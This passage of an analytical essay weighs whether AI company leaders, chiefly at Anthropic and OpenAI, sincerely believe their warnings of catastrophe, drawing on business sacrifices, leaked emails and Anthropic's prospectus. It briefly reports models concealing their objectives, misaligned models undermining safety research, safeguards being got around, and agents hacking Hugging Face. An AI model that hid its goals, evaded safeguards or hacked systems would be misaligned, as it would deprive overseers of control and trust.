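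However, some of the methods work without secret papers. Researchers could code AI companies' technical reports, advertisements and statements to legislators as Supran and Oreskes did. They could also compare what companies said about an AI bill before and after it became likely to pass, as long as its chances had changed for a reason other than new evidence about the danger.

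## Have AI companies given up money or position for safety?

Outsiders who can't see an AI company's private files can still look at what it has given up. A sacrifice meets the separation condition only if the company expected to lose more than it would gain in reputation. The sacrifice is also better evidence if the company could not easily reverse it and could not have earned the same credit by giving up less.

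### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was already working for the US military under a contract worth up to $200 million when their dispute began. It objected only to the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

After Anthropic refused in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from using its products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

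The contract was a small loss. Huxiu's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025, so the whole contract was worth about 2% of that. The designation put much more revenue at risk, because it could drive away private customers who also work for the government. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, although a company that is suing has a reason to stress its losses. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic again warned of lost revenue in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions, so this warning was not a forecast.

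Anthropic knew much of what it stood to lose by refusing. The Pentagon had threatened the designation before the company gave its final answer, as Huxiu notes. That makes the refusal better evidence than its decision to delay releasing Claude in 2022, when nobody knew how valuable a chatbot would be.

Anthropic also had an easier option. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, with stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic could have sought similar wording and told the public that it had protected its principles.

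The publicity helped Anthropic. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business contracts, so new consumer subscriptions could replace only some of what it stood to lose. A reputation for principle may help more with hiring. Huxiu counts 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who went the other way, though many may have moved for other reasons.

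By September Anthropic's annual recurring revenue had passed $60 billion, so it could afford the dispute. But that doesn't show that the dispute was profitable. Anthropic's coding tools were selling extremely well, and it might have grown even faster with the government as a customer.

Some of Anthropic's investors thought Amodei was making a mistake. They complained that he ignored experienced technology executives even about serious threats to the company, including this one, according to iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article in The Information. Investors had reason to welcome a profitable publicity stunt, so their complaints suggest that they expected the refusal to cost more than it earned, unless they objected only to how he handled it.

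The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. These rulings affect how much the refusal will cost Anthropic, but not what it believed when it refused.

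Of the acts considered here, this is probably the best evidence that an AI company's leaders will accept a loss for a principle. It is less direct evidence that they believe their warnings of catastrophe, because someone could refuse to help with mass surveillance while thinking that talk of human extinction was nonsense.

### Customers controlled from China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries where it does not offer Claude. It had already barred users inside China, but until then subsidiaries in places such as Singapore had been able to buy access legally.

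An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times at the time that the policy would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would be about the size of the Pentagon contract, and it would recur every year.

Anthropic benefited in several ways from cutting off Chinese developers. They can train their own models on answers collected in bulk from a rival's model, so cutting them off protects Anthropic's lead. The policy also suited a government that wanted to keep advanced AI from China, and a company can quickly reverse its terms of sale. The decision may well have been sincere, since Amodei has warned for years about authoritarian governments building powerful AI, but a company that cared only about its position against Chinese competitors might have made it too.

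### Holding back Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected organisations would get access, so that they could repair their own systems first. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October post in which Amodei said Anthropic had had models of this class since February and had kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

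The claim is plausible. Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. If so, Anthropic's lead over that competitor in this one skill lasted about eight months, and the public could not buy Mythos for half of that time.

Critics suspected that "too dangerous to release" was a sales pitch. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, thought it was probably something between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him that the model was good and useful but not magical. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but could not tell how much the model improved on existing ways of finding flaws.

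Epoch's review makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but it reveals less about the company's motive, because a company can just as easily advertise a real danger. When Amodei later argued for stronger laws, he called Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic example of AI's power and risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call his proposals marketing and an attempt to lock in the company's dominance.

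The restriction may also have cost Anthropic less than four months of sales. The early partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, the sort of customers Anthropic wanted, although it gave partners up to $100 million in free use. Very large models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have had to ration Mythos anyway.

An early release could also have been bad for business. When Anthropic released models of this class widely in June, the US government imposed export controls on them within days, and the company shut off access. According to Masnick, the government acted because Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told it about a way around the safeguards. Anthropic resumed selling the models in July. If the government reacted like this after four extra months of work on safeguards, even a purely selfish company would have had good reason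 not to release the model in February.

The delay is moderate evidence that Anthropic was sincere. It gave up some of its lead, which is harder to replace than revenue, but it was ahead at the time and also had several commercial reasons to wait.

### Outside evaluators

Amodei promised in September to let in outside evaluators whether or not other companies did. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the same access as employees and kept no veto over what they publish, according to *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026). Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and it gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

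OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal, since a report that a model is unsafe is much less useful once millions of people are using it.

Giving six evaluators desks and passwords costs a company almost nothing, but the company risks that they will discover something embarrassing and tell the public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR has already questioned how Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models, although METR agreed that the risk was low. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding could alarm legislators, but it could also please investors.

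The timing slightly favours Anthropic, which made its promise on 12 September, before the White House asked the whole industry for similar steps at the end of that month. OpenAI signed its agreements after the request, when refusing would have looked bad. Anthropic might have foreseen the request, but it could not have been sure it would come.

Both companies can eventually end these arrangements, and the evaluators can only report what they see, not stop a company from training or using a model. A sincere executive might therefore offer such an arrangement as a first step toward a real check, while a strategic one might offer it with no intention of going further.

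### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. He recommended a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait Anthropic is adopting on its own is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

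That gap isn't necessarily hypocritical. Even a frightened executive could reasonably choose a shorter wait, because slowing down alone achieves less than a common rule. But a company that wanted publicity would also choose a wait short enough not to hurt its business.

During the wait, Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make their work 10% faster, they lose about a day and a half of progress in a 14-day wait and nine days in a 90-day wait. If it would double their speed, they lose two weeks in a 14-day wait. The promise therefore slows Anthropic very little now, but would slow it much more in the situation the promise is meant for. Amodei calls the period an experiment that may grow longer. Whether Anthropic lengthens or drops it as models improve will be better evidence of the company's sincerity than the announcement was.

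Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on the same day. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior people who had been making models more capable.

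Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay put nearly half of it at risk. The delay may have set Anthropic back less than that, because the company can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments, and a training run that begins later can use better methods. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which any company would want to do before its rivals or foreign spies found them.

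Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. Investors may have liked the delay, the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's competitors, or something unrelated to the essay. But they evidently did not think the company had ruined its prospects. The Straits Times points out that the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so Amodei had reason to worry about how investors would react to bad news.

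OpenAI took a similar step when it paused training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Almost any company would stop to investigate after an accident like that, if only to reassure customers and regulators. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident caused Anthropic's delay. If that is right, his decision needs a different explanation, and concern about the next model is an obvious one.

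Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 might also count as a sacrifice, since a listing would have raised a great deal of money. He gave unfinished safety work as a reason. But the decision only postponed the listing, and an executive who doubted what investors would pay could have given the same reason. Anthropic went ahead with its listing, and Huxiu reports that people familiar with the matter argue that the disclosure required of a public company supports Anthropic's safety commitments. The two companies made opposite choices, and each was able to present its choice as good for safety.

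### Offers that depend on everyone else

The companies have offered to give up much more if their rivals do the same. In June Anthropic proposed that frontier developers build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down or pause if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no company pass a limit without showing that its safeguards were adequate. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

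A company gives up almost nothing by making an offer like this while other companies are unlikely to accept it. The same was true of ExxonMobil's support for a carbon tax. But a sincere executive might also make such an offer conditional, for the reasons given in the models of racing.

Such an offer is more informative once a competitor responds, because the company that made it then has to negotiate, make excuses or go quiet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's offer on 4 December. OpenAI had suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains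 models by rewarding success at tasks and can make them more capable without making them better at predicting text.

Publishing the figures put Anthropic at a small but real disadvantage, since rivals can learn something about its models from them. Kaplan's objections are technically reasonable, but they would also be useful to a company that wanted to seem cooperative while the talks went nowhere. The two companies can show fairly easily whether the objections are sincere or a way of stalling by agreeing on a better measure, though neither had much time to do so before 5 December.

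### Promises that became weaker

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping future AI systems under human control. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team meant to use it. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to 20% and that the company repeatedly rejected its requests for more.

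The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not of everything it bought later. If OpenAI's supply then grew tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the total. This makes the reported failure look worse, because the promise was becoming easier to keep each year. The most likely innocent explanation is that chips were scarce in the first year, when every team wanted more of them.

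OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company that capped investors' profits, with any excess going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it backed down in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the arrangement completed that October, the nonprofit still appoints the board and owns about a quarter of the company, but the profit caps are gone.

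OpenAI's caps on investor returns were a promise to give up money if AI became extremely profitable. They cost investors nothing in 2019, when OpenAI had almost no revenue, and OpenAI removed them once they might matter. Defenders can reply that no company could raise the hundreds of billions needed for computing power on the old terms. That may be true, but the promise was worth something only if OpenAI kept it when doing so was expensive.

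Anthropic has kept more of its original structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of its directors. A company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters. Outside investors therefore gave up a good deal of control, and the founders gave up less. The trust would provide much stronger evidence if it ever used its power against the founders.

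But Anthropic weakened its best-known promise in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training any model that reached certain capability levels unless it could be sure the model was safe. It replaced this with a more flexible policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive's explanation that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

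OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any relaxation and keep its protections stronger than that developer's.

Both revisions make the original promises weaker evidence of sincerity. Anthropic knew it had competitors when it published its policy in 2023, and it received credit for a unilateral commitment during the years when no model came near the thresholds. But a sincere executive could also have learned, as competition intensified, that stopping alone would do little good. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, replies that companies created the race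 they now complain about by not pushing to make their voluntary commitments law. His argument is stronger against companies that lobbied to keep the commitments voluntary than against any that asked for binding rules at the time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Comparable acts at the other frontier developers are harder to find. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made it a condition that their technology would not be used for military purposes. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons but dropped that promise in February 2025, nearly the reverse of what Anthropic did a year later. Google had also built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and hesitated to release it, but Google earns most of its money from search and had plenty to lose from an unreliable chatbot that answered people's questions.

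In 2023, Meta declined to release Voicebox, a model that imitates voices, because of the risk of misuse. This was a real restriction for a company that usually gave its models away, but it cost Meta little revenue. Meta's leaders have also warned less about catastrophe than their rivals have, so a lack of sacrifices is weaker evidence about their sincerity.

Musk has warned of extinction for more than a decade, but he had already incorporated xAI when he signed the March 2023 letter that asked others to pause. xAI later accepted the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses. His supporters might point out that xAI began far behind, so it had no lead to give up and its caution would not have slowed other companies, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any company that isn't in the lead.

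### Amodei's list, and Calvin's

In November Amodei claimed that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead. He cited his October post, which was a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and named nine decisions from the previous year. Three of them were the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, the rule on Chinese-controlled customers and the Mythos delay. Mowshowitz summarises the others, whose costs and gains are less even:

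| Decision | Likely cost | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53 | Anger from the White House and much of the industry | Influence over the law |
| Strict filters on questions about biology | Lost sales to scientists, which rivals exploit | Lower risk of a disaster traced to Claude |
| Publishing an essay calling for strong federal rules | Political hostility | Influence and attention |
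| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Friction with Nvidia, an important supplier | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Publishing long reports on its models' risks | Staff time and embarrassing admissions | Trust from customers and researchers |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $88 billion at the first day's closing value, if this means 5% of the company | Goodwill |

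The stock is by far the largest sum, but giving to the public does not necessarily make AI safer. The biology filters are more relevant. Amodei says competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic, and customers would dislike a filter that blocks legitimate work. But the filters could still make commercial sense if Anthropic fears being blamed for an attack.

Amodei conceded that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the nine items, presumably meaning that it would be unreasonable to do so every time. It would be if each act needed a separate hidden motive, but a strategy of building a reputation as the responsible AI company could explain most of them. The Pentagon refusal fits that strategy least well, because the government had threatened to punish the company and a compromise was available.

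Calvin's own list has nine points in the other direction, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weakened scaling policy. Amodei replied that the first four items were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three others better, including a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a faulty set-up and that the company later withdrew. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did give up a lot through the decisions on Amodei's list, though he suspects that circumstances the public cannot see forced several of them.

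Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue by turning away the Pentagon, Chinese-controlled customers and probably some biologists. The evidence that it has given up any of its lead is weaker. It delayed Mythos and postponed a training run, but only by weeks or months, while it was at or near the front, and in neither case did it decide to let a rival stay ahead. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin put the remark on his list, and Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. A company that believes this can sincerely sacrifice almost anything except first place, but first place is also what a purely commercial company would most want to keep.

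## Do executives say the same thing in private, to investors and to the public?

Private statements can be better evidence of belief than speeches, because an executive who warns of catastrophe only for effect has little reason to keep doing so where outsiders cannot hear. If the heads of AI companies did not believe their warnings, they would probably rarely mention the danger in private emails and notes, or would joke about it.

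Private messages are limited evidence of sincerity. Executives usually write them to persuade someone, such as a cofounder, a donor or an employee who might leave, and may warn of danger only because the reader is worried about it. Like other tests for lying, checking private messages also cannot detect motivated reasoning.

Outsiders also see only some of the private messages. Lawyers quote the lines that help their client, and employees leak what annoys them, so the released documents may be unrepresentative. ExxonMobil made this objection about its own documents. Most of the released documents about AI come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Far fewer have come out of Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which makes the sincerity of those companies harder to judge but isn't evidence for or against it.

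### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity he had funded into a business. Both sides published old emails to support their cases.

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit project whose staff would be paid like employees of a successful start-up.

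This email is some evidence for the sincere reading. Altman started from the question of whether AI could be stopped, and what he told Musk matched his public blog post from that February, which said superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But an ambitious founder with no fears of his own could have sent the same email, because Musk was already famous for fearing AI and was rich enough to pay for a laboratory. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and his lawsuit alleged that Altman had won him over by echoing his fears.

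Before OpenAI existed, Altman was already expressing the convenient belief that AI is dangerous but safer in the right hands. But he did so in the email in which he proposed creating OpenAI, so the email cannot show whether the belief or the ambition came first.

In June 2015, eight years before he called for regulation in the Senate, Altman told Musk that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a public letter about regulation until their new laboratory was under way. That suggestion could have been sincere, if he thought people would take the letter more seriously from someone who was building AI, or strategic, if he wanted his own laboratory established before anyone wrote the rules.

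The emails also show a clear difference between OpenAI's public and private positions. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research. A few weeks later, its cofounder Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". So the founders were getting credit for openness they already expected to reduce. But one of Sutskever's reasons for reducing it was that an unscrupulous developer might use published research to build something unsafe. His email is evidence that the founders managed their public image and that they took the danger seriously.

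Much of the correspondence is about beating Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he feared what would happen if it won. By the end of 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he gave the organization a 0% chance of mattering beside Google unless it changed dramatically and raised billions of dollars a year. His fear of Google seems real, but it also supported his proposals that he control OpenAI or that it become part of Tesla.

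In September 2017 Musk's cofounders Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that the structure under discussion could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. They also did not understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with Altman for nearly two years and still could not tell what motivated him, so people who know him only from essays and testimony are unlikely to do much better.

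### Brockman's notes and the trial

Brockman's private notes are unusual because he apparently wrote them for himself, so he had nobody to persuade. In 2017, while the founders were arguing with Musk about creating a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In another note he worried that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and changed its form three months later, "then it was a lie".

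The question about a billion dollars is strong evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich. It shows much less about whether he thought AI was dangerous, since someone who wants to be rich can also fear a catastrophe. The other note shows that he cared, at least in private, about whether the founders were being honest. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively.

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and saw hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and then took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case on 18 May. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal.

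OpenAI won because Musk had missed the deadline for bringing his claims, so the verdict did not vindicate its founders' motives. The case raised the question of whether Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust with Musk and then violated it, but the court could dismiss his claims without deciding that (Fortune, 2026).

### Page Hedley's coalition

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Alexander quotes its account of Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In a presentation to OpenAI's executives, Hedley outlined how the company might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO.

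Hedley recalled that Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors. Whatever Hedley told him, Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

The episode supports the view that Amodei's warnings are sincere. Four years before he helped found Anthropic, he paid someone to work on the problem of racing, at a company where the idea was apparently unwelcome. Alexander adds that Amodei led a faction at OpenAI that pushed for safety, usually lost to Brockman's, and constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei voiced his fear to colleagues who found it annoying, which makes it less likely that it was an act.

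Brockman's reaction fits the strategic reading better. Someone who feared a race might well have doubted that a coalition would work, but would probably have asked how to make it work before asking how it would help OpenAI win. A defender could reply that Brockman believed, as Altman had written in 2015, that the safest outcome was for OpenAI to win the race. OpenAI was also a small nonprofit competing with Google, and it needed to raise money.

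The account depends on Hedley's memory of conversations nine years earlier, and he has since campaigned against OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. But it agrees with Brockman's own notes from the same year. It is also relevant to Brockman's position in November 2026, by which time he and Altman were themselves proposing an agreement among laboratories.

The New Yorker also described private memos about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, compiled what Farrow and Marantz called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei both later started rival companies. If their complaints are accurate, all of Altman's statements deserve less trust, including his warnings and assurances, but the complaints would not show that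 he thinks AI is harmless.

### Amodei's messages to staff

In July 2025 WIRED published extracts from a message in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He had often warned that authoritarian governments might use AI to entrench themselves, and Anthropic had refused Saudi money the year before. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had easily $100 billion or more of capital, and that Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He concluded that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

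Amodei distinguished accepting money from giving up control. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because they would give its rulers power over the technology itself. He conceded that the prospect of further investment could give investors some influence over Anthropic, and planned to see how much the company could raise without giving them anything else. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

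If Amodei had only pretended to worry about dictators, he would have had little reason to describe the objections in such detail. But he was writing to hundreds of people, many of whom had joined Anthropic for its principles, so even a cynical chief executive would have had to address the objections. He also expected outsiders to accuse the company of hypocrisy, which suggests he thought the news would come out.

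The message is better evidence of Amodei's priorities. When a principle conflicted with Anthropic's place at the frontier, he gave up part of the principle. One would expect this from an executive whose belief is genuine but convenient, and also from one who correctly thinks that a careful company must stay in the lead to do any good. The message is about dictators rather than human extinction, so it is only indirect evidence about his warnings of catastrophe.

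Another message leaked in March 2026, after OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon. In it, Amodei told staff that OpenAI's safeguards were mostly "safety theater", and that OpenAI had wanted to placate its employees while Anthropic had wanted to prevent abuses. He later apologised for the tone. He gave staff the same reason for refusing the Pentagon's terms as he had given in public, but he criticised OpenAI much more harshly. He also had a strong reason to convince staff that Anthropic was the honourable company, since a dispute with the government was threatening it.

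### What the companies told investors

Statements to investors are a useful comparison because investors want to hear that a company will make money, and the law punishes companies that mislead them.

OpenAI used to tell investors in its for-profit company that they would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. This matched its public claims about how much AI might change, but the warning was about profits, not safety.

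OpenAI's current account of the risks is still secret because it submitted its draft registration statement confidentially to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). At the same time, Altman published a long post arguing that AI should be widely distributed instead of controlled by a few companies or governments (Business Today, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*). OpenAI has since postponed its listing, probably until 2027 (Barmann, 2026, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*), so outsiders cannot yet compare the post with its prospectus.

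More is known about Anthropic. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. While Amodei was warning the public about the dangers of a race, his company was telling investors that the race was worth winning. Both messages may have been true, but each audience mainly heard the one that suited it.

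The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*). That is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output, but it is not a forecast, because a potential market is what a company would earn if it won every possible customer. Karpf contrasts the figure with Amodei's call for a slowdown and treats the contrast as evidence that commercial ambition comes first.

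The $30 trillion figure is consistent with the warnings, because both depend on the claim that AI will be able to do much of what people do. An executive would be inconsistent if they told investors that AI was about to transform the economy and told legislators that it was too weak to be dangerous. The figure also shows how much Amodei's company stands to gain if people believe AI is powerful. The same applies to Musk, since SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion.

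### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. It is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. On the cover, Anthropic tells buyers that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its purpose of developing AI responsibly.

The risk section goes well beyond the usual warnings about competition. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its best models have shown they could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic also admits that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals differ from its developers', could undermine that work. Anthropic adds that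 it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are because they have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

The table compares the prospectus with what Anthropic and Amodei have told the public. Its entries on self-improvement and slowing down rely on Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

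| Subject | To the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | "Concerns have been raised" that AI could pose existential risks |
| AI that improves AI | It could outrun people's ability to control the results | Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it |
| Slowing down | The industry must pace the frontier | Apart from admitting evaluators, Anthropic will not do this alone |
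| Safeguards | Anthropic has the "strongest safeguards" | They are incomplete, and people have already got around them |

The largest difference concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Amodei's September essay gave it as a main reason to slow down, and six weeks later Anthropic's prospectus described it to investors as essential to the business. The two statements can be reconciled, since a company might need something to survive and still want everyone to approach it slowly. But people who read only the essay would not have learned how heavily Anthropic was betting on recursive self-improvement, and the prospectus alone might not have shown investors how much Amodei feared it.

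Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to look as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, this is evidence against the view that executives warn of extinction to attract investors, since Anthropic should then have made those warnings more prominent in the document it used to sell its shares. Playing down the danger to investors fits better with the view that executives strategically adjust their message to the audience. A sincere executive might also do this, on a lawyer's advice.

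Later events support Mowshowitz's view that the prospectus understated what Anthropic would do for safety. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and the pause in releases. Those steps go further than one would expect from a company willing to slow down only if its rivals did.

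### What legal liability adds

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important or omits something it had to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the officers who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show that they checked it carefully. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that Anthropic had been able to talk about extinction for five years with few consequences for the company, and that writing about it under these legal rules would be different.

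This makes a prospectus more reliable than an essay, but mostly when it reassures investors rather than warns them, because investors who lose money sue over risks a company hid and almost never over risks it exaggerated. Even Nvidia warns in its annual reports that irresponsible uses of its technology could lead to liability, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the worries about AI catastrophe "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026).

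Anthropic had especially little choice about mentioning extinction. Its head of alignment science had discussed the possibility in public a few weeks earlier, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question of how the lawyers would word it. Suppose executives who believed the warning would include it with probability 0.98, and executives who did not would include it with probability 0.9 because their lawyers insisted. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so including the warning would raise the probability that they believe it from 50% to 52%.

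The wording of a warning is more informative than its presence. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company which writes "we believe" in a registration statement can be liable if it does not actually believe what follows, a rare case of the law testing sincerity directly. Anthropic wrote "We believe" about its prediction that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy. About extinction it wrote that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by others, which would be true even if no executive shared them. It did state as its own view that there is a risk of AI systems taking harmful actions "independently and at scale". So Anthropic's leaders accepted legal responsibility for believing that AI is powerful and could do serious harm on its own, but not for believing that it might kill everyone.

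Disclosing a risk of extinction also gives investors little reason to avoid a company's shares. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If it did, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would government bonds and every other investment, so the choice between them depends on the other 90%. A smaller accident that left the investor alive and Anthropic facing enormous claims is a much stronger reason to avoid its shares. The admissions about insurance and failed safeguards are therefore more likely to deter investors than the sentence about humanity, and deserve more weight as evidence of candour.

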